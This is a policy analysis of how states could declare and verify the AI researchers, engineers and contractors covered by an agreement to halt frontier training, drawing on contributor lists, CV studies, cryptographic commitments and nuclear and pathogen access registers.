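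Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 people but do not break the figure down. Attendance would be a very loose criterion for the list. It would include students and recruiters but miss engineers whose employers don't let them travel or publish.

For hardware, Scher and colleagues added up the total headcount of ten companies, including the chipmakers TSMC, Intel and Nvidia, and got 896,000. Samsung (263,000) and Huawei (208,000) make up more than half of that, and most of their employees have nothing to do with AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the core technical staff are probably a small subset, and that there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers.

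By one estimate, millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical AI knowledge. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025. About 4.8 million students have taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course, and there are an estimated 47 million professional software developers worldwide. A list that size would be of little use to a verifier, so a workable skill criterion would have to require far more than basic knowledge.

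### What contributor lists leave out

Published contributor lists are the main evidence for these numbers. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors among the 287 people credited for GPT-4, 222 among 529 for Llama 3, and 712 among 1,254 for Gemini. These counts are hard to compare because each company defined core contributors in its own way, as Meta did with its fractions of project time, so Gemini did not necessarily need eight times as many core staff as GPT-4.

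Baker and colleagues left out outside collaborators whom the reports listed separately. They also note that OpenAI thanked Microsoft for designing and managing the infrastructure used to train GPT-4, which suggests that the count of 287 omits the engineers who did that work. Even careful teams can get different totals from the same published document. Baker and colleagues found 529 contributors to Llama 3, while Scher and colleagues found 559 authors. A verifier should expect larger gaps when it compares a state's declaration with its own estimate.

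More recent reports suggest that core teams can be small, but they don't settle the matter. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho et al., 2026) lists 25 core contributors and 35 others for a Korean language model. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang et al., 2026) names 48 core contributors to a Chinese one, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal et al., 2026) names about 75 for Google's open model. All of these are below Luan's 150. But none of the models led the field when it came out, and each team could build on published work and, in Google's case, on the much larger effort behind Gemini. The leading developers tend to publish less about their staff, so outsiders can't check the figures that matter most for an agreement.

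### Judging skill from CVs

If the authorities cannot rely on publications, they would probably have to judge skill from CVs. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *How much technical talent is there?* (March 2026), to find out whether IT consultancies employ people who could do AI safety research. They identified 403 firms that offer machine-learning services and together employ 3.27 million people. Their median estimate was that 1,121 of these people are highly technical machine-learning researchers, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165, a more than twelvefold range.

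To calibrate their method, two reviewers read 585 LinkedIn profiles and judged that 153 of the people met a demanding definition, which included being able to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch. The team then ran three keyword filters and three language models over the same profiles and combined the results statistically. The combined method identified 79 percent of the people the reviewers had accepted and rejected 93 percent of the others.

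Those rates are not good enough to draw up a list, because the skill is so rare. If a verifier applied the same test to all 3.27 million employees, it would find about 890 of the 1,121 researchers and wrongly flag about 240,000 other people. The number of false alarms might be lower, because some of the test profiles came from AI companies, where even the non-experts look like experts. But the test would still have to improve enormously to produce a usable list.

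To deal with this problem, Schons and colleagues started by assuming that such researchers make up 10 percent of staff at consultancies with fewer than 100 employees and 0.1 percent at those with more than 10,000. This keeps the total plausible, but the total then partly reflects the assumption.

The assumptions failed badly when the team tried the method on AI developers. The method estimated that Anthropic had nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, and that Mila, a large AI research institute in Quebec, had none. Schons and colleagues attribute this partly to missing individual profiles for some organizations, for which they had only keyword counts. But the estimates were also low where language models had read the profiles. The three models flagged 397, 454 and 845 people at OpenAI, and the combined method reduced these counts to 96, although OpenAI credited 470 people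 for GPT-5 alone.

The study estimated that Upstage, a smaller South Korean AI company, had 13 machine-learning researchers, with an interval from 7 to 23. A year later, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) listed 40 Upstage employees as contributors to the company's latest model. Upstage may have hired since the estimate, and some of the 40 might not meet the study's definition. But if Upstage had declared all 40, a verifier who trusted the CV estimate would have thought the number far too high.

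People could also dispute the definition. Schons and colleagues told the language models to reject people who mainly program AI chips without designing models. That makes sense in a search for safety researchers, but it would exclude many of the infrastructure engineers whom a role criterion would cover. Ingrid Dahl, the fictional engineer who spreads training runs across many chips, would probably not have made the list.

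For a practical test, the team also approached 97 companies, of which 20 applied and eight did a three-day trial. They had to adapt a published method for making a model forget what it has learned. Three companies earned a recommendation, each scoring above 90 percent, two earned a conditional one, and three earned none. The results show that some consultancies have very capable staff. They are little help in judging whether the CV scores were right, because more than half of the companies approached were not among the 403, and the team did not connect the trial results to individual CVs.

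A test like this measures skill much better than a CV does, but only if people want to pass. The profiles in the study came from people who wanted to look skilled to employers and clients. If looking skilled put them on a government list and meant being interviewed by a foreigner, some would remove the relevant lines from their profiles or do badly on purpose. A skill criterion would work best with records that people cannot easily change, such as past employment on a frontier model.

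### Hard cases

The consultancy study also shows why contractors should be listed by role or access. Of the 403 firms, 81 accounted for about four-fifths of the estimated researchers. But those 81 firms employed 2.9 million people, so listing all their technical staff would make it hard to find the roughly 890 relevant researchers. The sample also included Cohere and Mistral AI, which train their own models and would appear on any list of AI developers. For the other firms, it would be sensible to list only the consultants who work on a covered project.

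Data annotators, who write or grade the examples that models learn from, are a more awkward kind of contractor. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists them as authors under their own heading. If Tarnwell used 600 annotators from an outsourcing company and the agreement counted their work as part of reinforcement learning, they would more than double its list of 495 people. Most annotators could not train a model, so it would be enough to declare how many there are and name only the people who decide what the examples should teach.

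Academics can work closely on a frontier model without being employees of the developer. Of the 52 contributors whom Park and colleagues name, 12 belong to universities, three of them in the United States. An employer criterion would miss all 12. A record criterion would include them, even any who gave only occasional advice, so it would be fairer to list those who had access to the code or the cluster. This would still leave out academics who work on their own ideas with their own small clusters, and some of them could do important work, since many past innovations needed little hardware. An agreement could cover them by requiring universities to register restricted projects and name the staff, instead of listing every professor of machine learning.

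The draft by Scher and colleagues covers chip designers because it restricts research on better AI chips. Listing them all would be a huge effort because the hardware companies are so large, and it would be more convenient to monitor the tools they use. Scher notes that designers depend on software from a handful of companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and on technical kits from the factories that will make the chips. The verifier could work with these suppliers to check that only authorized organizations use their products, and only for permitted work. The state would then need to declare only the leaders of the permitted projects. Other chip staff could still be valuable witnesses. One person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several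 layers of approval.

Data-center staff could also be witnesses. Baker and colleagues point out that contributor lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centers, although they could report certain violations. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests interviewing technicians who know how to build data centers as one way to find hidden chips. A technician replacing faulty parts might notice a room of undeclared machines, even if she doesn't know what they are computing. The verifier could contact her through her employer, so listing her by name would be justified only if she could also access the weights.

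Former staff would soon make up much of any list. Of the 60 people credited for A.X K1, ten had a different affiliation by the time Cheon and colleagues published their report. DeepSeek marks people who have left the team, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that at least two of those listed without the mark in June 2026 had it by September. An agreement that stopped large training runs would also end many current roles. If the list covered only people doing the work on the day the agreement took effect, a company could shorten it by closing a team the week before. The baseline declaration should therefore include anyone who did the work within a fixed period before that day, perhaps three years, and people who stay out of the field should eventually come off the list.

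There is a strong case for leaving safety researchers off the list, because the point of a halt is to give them time to work, and some might avoid the field if it brought monitoring. But their work is often hard to separate from the rest of model development. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model both more obedient and more capable. *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists the alignment leads, who worked on making the model behave as intended, in the same group as the leads for the reward model and for training overall.

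A skill criterion would almost certainly catch safety researchers. Schons and colleagues drew some of their examples from safety organizations to get enough experts, and the keywords that counted in a person's favor in their filter included "interpretability" and the name of a training program for safety researchers. Exempting safety researchers by job title would give a state an easy excuse to leave out anyone it wanted. A better compromise would be to list those who have access to a covered project's weights or training code, and leave out those who study only models that anyone can download.

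People who mainly direct AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could fall outside almost every criterion. Suppose a product manager at Tarnwell with a history degree has several hundred agents run experiments overnight, then picks the most promising results for them to continue. She writes no training code and has published nothing, and a CV filter would miss her. The access criterion would cover her only if the company's systems traced each agent's permissions back to the person who started it.

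Such cases are likely to become more common as AI systems do more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that even if AI could do all the engineering, people might remain as leaders, data-center staff, and overseers of AI systems. None of these jobs fits neatly into categories such as pretraining or training infrastructure. Agents could also reduce the number of people a project needs, which would make each omission from the list more serious.

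An agreement could treat people who set tasks for AI agents as if they did the tasks themselves. A product manager whose agents work on reinforcement learning would then count as a reinforcement learning researcher. Her boss, who reads a weekly summary and occasionally suggests a new direction, would be harder to classify. One test would be whether a person can start, stop or change an experiment, since the company's systems could record that. A state could object that the boss never used this power, but it would then have to explain why he had it.

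## What an entry would contain and who would hold the list

Once the parties agree on whom to declare, they must decide how much the verifier learns about them. A state could report only headcounts by category, or submit a list of staff under code numbers. It could also keep the names at the national authority and show them on request, or give all of them to the verifier. More detail lets the verifier check more, but it also makes a leak more useful to a rival company, a recruiter or an intelligence service.

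### Headcounts and treaty practice

Tarnwell, the invented developer, has 180 people in roles that the agreement covers. Under the least revealing option, its state would report three numbers: 100 researchers and research leads, 50 infrastructure engineers and 30 contractors. An inspector could compare these with the payroll or with last year's figures. If the payroll for those teams listed 190 people, the state would have to explain the extra ten, but the inspector would not know who they were and could not pick anyone to interview. Headcounts also don't reveal substitutions. If Tarnwell sent ten of its best researchers to a secret project and hired ten new graduates, the reported number would still be 100.

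Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already exchange such figures. The convention has no inspectors, so its members fill in yearly forms to reassure one another. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* include one for each facility with a large role in a state's biological defense program. The state enters the "total number of personnel" and divides it into military and civilian staff, then into scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff. It also lists the "scientific disciplines represented in the scientific/engineering staff" and the approximate number of contractors.

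The form has no field for staff names, but a later item calls for a list of the facility's public papers from the past 12 months, "to include authors, titles and full references". A scientist who published that year would therefore be named, while a colleague whose work was secret would only be counted in a total.

The question about disciplines would suit AI well. If a company declared 40 staff who only run existing models for customers, but listed reinforcement learning among their specialties, the verifier would have good reason to ask why.

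Declarations to nuclear inspectors describe projects in detail. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, covers some research that involves no nuclear material, because a state can get far in developing equipment such as enrichment centrifuges without using any uranium. AI has a similar problem with small experiments. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) lists what a state should provide for each project: the organization and its address, the title and project number, the state's connection to the work, its aims and progress, and any foreign partners. The list does not include who does the research. In a sample declaration from the fictional state of Ruritania, the entry for a project on reactor software gives the university building, sponsors and finishing date, but not the names or number of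 people working on it.

An AI agreement could not copy the protocol's treatment of private research. States must declare projects that they fund, authorize or control. For other private work, they need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only on a few sensitive subjects such as enrichment. Private companies do most frontier AI development, so the same rule would leave out much of what an agreement was meant to cover.

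Neither precedent supports a duty to name staff. There is a reason for an AI agreement to require more information about staff than the nuclear system does, because AI research leaves so little equipment to inspect, but this would be a new requirement for states.

Even headcounts can reveal sensitive information. If a company's reinforcement learning team grew from 10 people to 40 in a year, a rival would learn which research the company was prioritizing. A very small category can also identify someone, because people in the field may know who the only research lead on a subject is. An agreement could prevent such identification by merging categories with fewer than about five people into larger ones.

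### The fields of an entry

To declare more than headcounts, a state has to create an entry for each person. Seven fields would support most of the checks a verifier might want to make.

| Field | What it would hold | Check it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | A number that the person keeps for good | Find people entered twice and follow them between jobs |
| Employer | Who pays the person, and where they work if that differs | Compare with payroll and find contractors |
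| Role | Type of work, from a fixed list | Decide whether the person meets the criteria and choose whom to interview |
| Project | The project's number in the state's declaration of projects | Compare staff with computing use and find teammates |
| Start date | When the person began the current role | Look for late entries and gaps between jobs |
| Access level | Weights, training code, main cluster or none | Compare with login and badge records |
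| Previous employer | Where the person worked before | Match an arrival with a departure elsewhere |

The identifier matters most because names, as the contributor lists show, are unreliable. The national authority could issue each person a single number based on a passport or tax record, which it would not share. If Ingrid Dahl moved from her training job to the hospital software company, she would keep the same number.

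The project field could follow the IAEA's system, where each item is identified by state, declaration number and entry number, and later entries refer to earlier ones. An address precise enough for an inspector to visit would go in the project's record, so the state would not have to repeat it for each staff member.

The entry should leave out home addresses, family details and salaries. These details would be very useful to someone who wanted to recruit or threaten an engineer, but would do little to show whether she was working on a covered project.

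### Code numbers or names

The state could hand over all 180 of Tarnwell's entries with a code number in place of each name. The verifier could count the entries, look for people with access to the weights but no listed role, and track a code from one employer to another. An inspector could also stop someone in the building, ask for her code and compare the entry with what she says she does. If she had no code, the inspector might have found someone missing from the list.

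The weakness is that the state decides which person each code refers to. If the verifier asked to interview number 417, the state could send a well-rehearsed colleague instead. Codes also hide people's identities less well than they seem to. There may be only one research lead who joined Tarnwell from a particular rival last March, and anyone could identify her from her online CV in a minute. The state could blur the details by giving only the year she joined or the type of company she came from, but the verifier would then find it harder to match her arrival with a departure elsewhere.

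Under the next option, the national authority would keep the names and show some of them when asked. Scher suggests a similar arrangement for documents such as meeting notes and code changes, in which high-risk organizations would keep records and give inspectors the ones they request. He thinks this would be easier to implement than full-time auditors, and probably more acceptable, but would provide weaker evidence. For a staff list, the verifier could ask for the names behind 20 codes, check the people's identity documents and interview them. Rivals would learn only a few names, unless they broke into the authority's database.

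The verifier could also ask whether a particular person was on the list, but the authority could add that person before answering. Suppose an informant has seen an engineer called Jonas Reuter at an undeclared laboratory. If inspectors asked about him, the authority could write an entry overnight and then show it to them. The question would also warn the state that someone had noticed Reuter. The inspectors could hide their interest by asking about him along with 30 other people, but the authority could still add him.

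A verifier that held all the names could look up Reuter without telling anyone, search for people whom two states had both declared, and compare the whole list with outside records. This option allows the most checks but also exposes the most information, because any foreign service with a source inside the verifier could copy the entire list.

How much this matters depends on who the verifier is. Krawec notes that states' declarations to the IAEA are confidential, and thinks AI developers might be more willing to report their hardware on the same terms. Scher and colleagues say that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. But confidentiality would offer less protection under their own draft, because any names would be passed on to the United States and China.

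### Committing to a list without showing it

A state could also commit to a complete list of names while keeping it secret. Philippe, Glaser and Felten developed a method for this in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear and missile sites early in any talks, but this would have given an enemy a map of North Korea's most important military assets, which would be dangerous if the talks collapsed. Under the method, North Korea would keep the full declaration and hand over a short code calculated from it. It could then reveal one site at a time, and the United States could use the code to confirm that each site had been in the declaration from the start.

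The code is a hash. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Anyone can calculate the hash of a text, but it is not feasible to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash unless the text can be guessed.

Hashed names are easy to guess. If the state gave the verifier hashes of Tarnwell's 180 names, the verifier could hash the 2,708 names that Scher and colleagues counted in the credits for six models and look for matches. This would take a laptop less than a second.

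Hashing each name together with other fields would add little protection. Ten possible roles, 50 projects, four access levels and 1,825 start dates over five years give 3.65 million possible entries for each name. A single graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so it could try every possible entry for all 2,708 names in about ten seconds.

Philippe and colleagues add a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can identify a person by hashing guessed names. If the number is 256 bits long, it has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try. The state would reveal the number only when it opened that entry. Each entry needs its own number, because otherwise opening one entry would make all the others easy to guess. The verifier also supplies a random number for the state to include, which proves that the state calculated the hash after receiving it.

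The state arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree so that it can open entries separately. Suppose the list has four people. The state hashes their entries to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get E, C and D to get F, and E and F to get G. It gives the verifier only G. If Dahl's entry is A, the state can later prove that she was on the list by revealing her entry with its random numbers, plus B and F. The verifier calculates A, then E, then G, and compares the result with the G it already holds. The verifier learns nothing about the other three people. For Tarnwell's 180 people, the state would supply eight hashes along with the entry.

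This would solve the problem with Reuter. If the authority wrote an entry for him after hearing the question, it could not connect the entry to the G it had already handed over, so it would have to admit that he was missing from the list.

But the state might have put two entries for Reuter in the original list, one as a product engineer and one as a pretraining researcher, and opened whichever matched what the inspectors had found. Philippe and colleagues' design prevents a state from doing the same with sites. They divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and give each point a single place in the tree, where most entries would record that the point is empty. A person's stable identifier could determine their place in the same way, provided that the state could not issue anyone a second identifier. A tree with a place for every possible identifier might be impractically large, but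 Philippe and colleagues point to other cryptographic structures that do not need to store the empty places.

The verifier would also want a say in which entries the state opens, because a state that made its own choice would avoid any false ones. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, propose that a state that has promised to limit its missiles could show that some of its silos are empty, with a public random number generator helping to choose the silos and satellites photographing them. A similar draw could choose the people whose entries are opened.

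The state can also reveal an entry in stages, because Philippe and colleagues' design puts the hash of a second message inside the first. For staff, the first message could hold the role and project, and the second could hold the name. The state would reveal the name only before an interview. The second message needs its own random number, or a verifier who had seen the first could find the name by testing guesses against the hash.

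The hash proves only that the list has not changed, so it would not reveal that the state had left a secret team off the original. The verifier can also compare only the opened entries with payroll or visa records. Harack and colleagues propose building a data center that both sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing the inputs. They had AI workloads in mind, but the two sides could use one to compare a staff list with visa records and see only the mismatches. Nobody has built one yet, so a verifier that wanted to compare whole lists soon would need the names.

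### The list as a target

The main objection to a list of names is that rival companies could use it to choose whom to hire, and rival intelligence services could use it to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. A government could worry about its best AI engineers in the same way that North Korea worried about its weapons sites. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that what a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure.

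Governments have sought to recruit or capture foreign scientists before. Scher and colleagues mention Project Overcast, also known as Operation Paperclip, in which the United States secretly employed German rocket engineers after the Second World War. A list could also put people in physical danger. In the last months of that war, a joint British and American mission set out to capture German nuclear scientists. Data-protection law in many countries would limit what a government could collect about its researchers and send abroad.

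One reply is that many of the names are already public, since recruiters can find the people Google and Meta credit in their reports. This is true of those people, but not of engineers who have never published or anyone on a military project. A declaration would also be more current than a list of credits and much more specific about who does what.

Poaching might also matter less under an agreement that stopped frontier training. Companies pay very high salaries to people who can build the next model, and they would have less reason to if nobody could build it legally. But the employers still recruiting would include secret projects and countries outside the agreement, which its members would most want to keep these people away from.

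The verifier doesn't need to hold every name. The state could declare headcounts for each project and commit to a hashed list, then reveal a random sample of entries and those of anyone the verifier asks about. If the agreement collapsed, rivals would keep the names they had seen, perhaps a few dozen, and learn nothing about the rest. However, the verifier could not search the whole list, and it would have to tell the state whom it was asking about. That seems a reasonable trade at first, when the parties trust each other least, and they could agree to reveal more entries later.

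The state should be most careful with the access level. Contributor lists rarely show who can copy a model's weights, and a spy seeking them would start with those people. Tarnwell could keep that field in its own records, where an inspector could compare it with the login system without taking a copy.

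## Nuclear access registers and reliability programs

An AI developer's login system already contains a list of the people who can copy its model weights. That list is probably more accurate than any form the company would fill in for a government, because an engineer who is missing from it cannot work. Nuclear sites have relied on the same effect for decades. Their access registers list everyone authorized to enter a site or to use certain material, systems or information, and guards check the register at the gate. If a site leaves a welder off by mistake, he can't get in, so his employer will want the error corrected that morning.

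Access registers are an attractive source for personnel declarations because a worker who is wrongly left off one can't get into the site, so the omission is noticed. Someone missing from a treaty declaration would lose nothing, and a scientist who forgets to report an affiliation to a funding agency can carry on working. But access checks don't reveal names that should have been removed. No one complains when a retired colleague is still on the list, so the site has to find such entries itself. Much of the US regulation on nuclear access deals with that problem.

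### Access to power reactors

In the United States, the operator of each nuclear power plant decides who may enter it, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The rules apply to anyone who will enter the protected area without an escort. They also apply to people who never go there but could affect the plant's safety or security electronically, including from home, and to the officials who decide on access.

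Suppose a contractor sends a welder to a nuclear plant that has shut down to refuel. She signs a consent form, and the operator or contractor confirms her identity. A checker questions her employers from the past three years and finds out what she did during any periods when she was unemployed. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the checker must record this and find another source. The operator also checks her credit history, criminal record and references, who cannot be close relatives or housemates. She takes a psychological test and a course, with an exam, on spotting dangerous behavior in colleagues. A reviewing official then decides whether she is trustworthy and reliable, using information no more than 30 days old.

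The operator keeps a separate list of people who need to enter the vital areas, which contain the most important equipment. A manager who directs each person's work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. If the welder finishes her work in a vital area in early October and nobody removes her from the list, by early November her manager will have to either remove her or wrongly confirm that she still needs access.

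Other checks are less frequent. The welder's supervisor reviews her every year. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for people in sensitive jobs, such as guards, reactor operators and network administrators. If a check is late, the operator must withdraw access until it is done. Anyone who spends more than 30 days in a row outside such a program also loses access. The welder must promptly report any arrest, and the reviewing official must reconsider her access on the day the report arrives.

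Temporary workers move from one plant's shutdown to the next, and repeating every check would waste a lot of time. *The nuclear employee data system* describes a pilot database that a group of utilities paid for to avoid this repetition. The industry came to rely on a different database, the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). All 104 US plants used it in 2010, according to *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010), a news brief from Areva, the French company that administered it. Operators who join PADS commit to following a common vetting guideline published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association (NEI, 2014). A forum post on NukeWorker claims that two large operators do not use PADS. Even if that is true, federal rules require every operator to share adverse information with the others.

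If a nuclear plant operator learns something that casts doubt on a worker, it has until the end of that day to tell every other plant where she has access. If one plant has denied her access, no other may let her in, even with an escort, unless she passes the full initial check. She can correct inaccurate information and ask for an impartial internal review, but she stays out during the review. An operator that withdraws access only because its own paperwork is late may not record this as a denial, and it must remove any trace of the withdrawal once the check comes back clean. An AI list that followed engineers between employers would need a similar rule, or one late form could damage someone's career.

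### Programs for nuclear weapons

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) for nuclear weapons starts by classifying jobs as critical, controlled or neither. Under the department's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022), someone in a critical job has access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to tamper with it undetected, or could help launch it. Someone in a controlled job has access without that knowledge, or guards the weapons. A bomber pilot has a critical job and a crane operator a controlled one, while clerks and cooks without access have neither. Officials must keep the number of designated jobs to a minimum and review those jobs every year.

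Before anyone starts such a job, a certifying official reviews the candidate's background investigation, health records and personnel file, and conducts an interview. The criteria reproduced in President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* also require candidates to be US citizens. If a job cannot wait for the investigation, the official can certify someone provisionally. The entry list and the person's badge must show this status, and two provisionally certified people may not form a two-person team. A personnel declaration could mark unconfirmed entries in the same way, which would let a state submit its list on time without claiming to have checked everything.

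The Energy Department, which builds and maintains nuclear weapons, has a Human Reliability Program (HRP). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, it covers people who work with or guard nuclear explosives, people with access to the most sensitive quantities of bomb material, and a few others who could do comparable damage. Before nominating a job that the rules do not already name, a manager must consider whether tighter locks or procedures would make the nomination unnecessary. Similarly, if an AI developer's office staff can open its training code, the developer should consider whether restricting their access would make it unnecessary to declare them.

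| | Defense Department (PRP) | Energy Department (HRP) | Power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an entry | People in critical or controlled jobs | People with access to nuclear explosives or the most sensitive bomb material | People with unescorted or electronic access |
| Security clearance | Top Secret or Secret | "Q", the department's highest | No general requirement |
| Drug tests | Mandatory | Random, at least yearly | Random, under a separate rule |
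| Lie-detector tests | Some command-and-control jobs | Some jobs | No general requirement |
| Renewal | New background investigation every five years | Full recertification every year | Yearly supervisor review; criminal and credit checks every three or five years |

The Human Reliability Program has the strictest renewal rule. Certification lasts at most 12 months. If someone has not been recertified by then, their supervisor must immediately take them off the work. An employee who transfers to another site keeps the original deadline. Anyone who has been off sick for five days in a row must see a site doctor or psychologist before returning.

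If a supervisor has reason to doubt someone's reliability, the supervisor must take that person off the work at once, bar them from areas that hold nuclear material, even with an escort, and tell management within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution and does not in itself affect pay. If the site's manager then revokes the certification, the employee has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or for a hearing before an administrative judge. The judge must resolve any doubt against the employee.

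Each service also reports to the Defense Department every year how many people hold certification, divided by region, type of employment, and whether the job is critical or controlled. It also reports how many people lost certification for each of nine reasons, from security violations to money problems. This is close to a headcount declaration, although the recipient is another office in the same government. In the late 1970s the program covered nearly 120,000 people and decertified about 5,000 of them a year. That rate, about 4 percent, could mean that supervisors were watching carefully or that the initial screening let in too many unsuitable people. The program must cover far fewer people now, because the United States has dismantled most of the weapons it had then.

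### Dangerous pathogens

The closest case in laboratory science is the US select agent program, which controls work on pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. The health and agriculture departments run it jointly. A laboratory must register and name everyone who will have access, and the FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and other records in a security risk assessment. The law bars some people, including anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Approval lasts at most three years, and the laboratory must notify the program when someone's access ends. Employers must also assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous agents, before they start and while they continue. The program covers a couple of hundred institutions and several thousand people.

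Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, which would make a list similar in size to the select agent program's. Many people in that program are also scientists who publish and change jobs, and the program shows that a government can require university laboratories, not just military sites, to name their staff. But the select agent program covers a published list of agents, which inspectors can look for in a freezer. An AI agreement would have to define covered work in a field where the important methods change every year and researchers can keep them in their heads.

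### Failures

In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests. It suspended 92 of the roughly 190 officers there for taking part or knowing about it. The officers held critical jobs under the nuclear personnel reliability program, in which everyone is supposed to report colleagues who may be unreliable. But investigators found the cheating only because they were looking into drug use by officers at several bases. Officers later said that anything less than a near-perfect score could harm a career. Relying on colleagues to report misconduct works badly when most of them take part or sympathize, as they might in a secret AI project.

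A more serious case involved Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory in Maryland. The FBI eventually concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access for years after the letters and died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. But a panel of behavioral experts who studied his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have learned of it by following up.

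The list was accurate in both cases. Malmstrom's roster named the right officers, and the Army knew that Ivins worked with anthrax. Officials were wrong about whether those people were reliable, which a verifier of an AI agreement would not need to know.

In 2015, the Pentagon found that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had spent about a decade sending out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation. Some of the spores were still alive, and nearly 200 laboratories may have received them. Staff at many of those laboratories were handling a controlled pathogen without being listed on any register, because Dugway's tests had wrongly shown that the samples were harmless. An AI company could similarly misjudge the size of a training run, treat it as below an agreement's threshold, and unintentionally leave everyone on the project off its list of declared personnel.

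### Tying an entry to computer access

An AI agreement could create the same incentive as a nuclear gate by having a developer's systems check for an entry before granting access. Tarnwell, the fictional developer, could set its main cluster to reject jobs from any account not linked to a current entry, and protect its training code and weights in the same way. A contractor who arrived without an entry would find out within an hour, and his manager would call the compliance office.

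Tarnwell could copy the reactors' 31-day rule to find people who should come off the list. Some of the 155 people who have access without a listed role probably keep it only because nobody took it away. If managers had to justify their access every month, the list would soon be shorter and the weights harder to steal. The reactor rule on remote electronic access would also help with drafting, since engineers can train models from anywhere.

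A nuclear register exists to prevent theft and sabotage, so it can safely leave out some people whom an AI register would need to include because they could advance a covered project. Under the Defense Department's manual, a visitor does not count as having access while watched by a certified person who could spot tampering. Under the same rule, an unlisted AI researcher could sit beside a listed colleague and tell her which experiments to run. She would stop him from deleting the weights, but the forbidden research would go ahead. The agreement would therefore have to cover people who direct experiments as well as those who log in.

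People who leave also drop off an access register. Certification under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) ends when someone moves to a job that doesn't require it, which makes sense if the danger is their access to warheads. But an AI researcher's knowledge is still valuable to a secret project after they lose access to the company's systems, so the state would have to list former staff separately.

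The biggest gap in access records is research outside large companies. A theorist who rents eight chips does not go through any access control. A government could require cloud companies to check the identity of everyone who rents AI chips, but a check that covered the theorist would also cover huge numbers of students and small businesses. Nuclear and pathogen registers avoid this problem because the dangerous material is hard to get. For AI, access records look most useful at declared companies with large clusters and much less useful for small groups.

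### What AI developers do now

AI companies restrict who can access their models, but they say much less about how they vet the people they let in. In May 2025 Anthropic announced new security measures, including a requirement that two people authorize access to model weights. The standard behind those measures did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, by which the company meant employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. An access register would list these employees.

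*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. It includes personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where governments and companies should work together. But vetting is not among the ten areas that participants rated most important, while better ways to control what AI agents may do ranked third.

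The agenda discloses a possible conflict of interest, since one contributor co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. But the invited experts did the ranking, and there is a good reason to rank agents high. If Tarnwell's cluster checked only human accounts for an entry in the register, work by agents would bypass the register unless each agent's account named the person responsible for it.

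Developers could not copy nuclear vetting wholesale. A reactor operator can get fingerprint-based criminal record checks because federal rules require them, while an AI company generally has to buy commercial background checks. The citizenship rule for weapons work would exclude a large share of the researchers at American AI companies. Some programs have also dropped checks they once applied to everyone. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, a counterintelligence evaluation is now required only for certain jobs.

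Vetting for reliability could weaken an agreement. Under the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), a certifying official who loses confidence in someone must decertify them. This is a sensible precaution around nuclear weapons, but a government with a secret AI project could use the same discretion to remove an engineer who had started asking questions, and to discredit her as unreliable if she went to the verifier. The declaration only needs to list who works on what. A company can vet its staff to protect its model weights, but medical, psychological and credit records should stay out of the declaration.

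### Convincing a rival state

Nuclear access registers protect a state from theft by its own insiders, so the state wants them to be accurate. Under an AI agreement, the state itself might cheat, and it would control the register. It could keep an accurate register for a secret laboratory and show the verifier only the register for its declared sites. It could also order a company to create accounts under false names.

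The closest thing to an international reliability program is in NATO. Some member countries have staff with access to US nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department's manual requires a US official to ensure that those countries run programs equivalent to the US Personnel Reliability Program. The United States therefore already relies on other governments' vetting, but those governments are allies, and both sides would suffer if someone stole the weapons. The United States and China have much less reason to trust each other's records.

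Both states have an interest in keeping criminals and foreign spies from stealing their best models. A state that controls access to its model weights through a register would weaken its own security by filling that register with false accounts. This gives a verifier some reason to believe the records at declared sites, but no reason to believe that every site has been declared.

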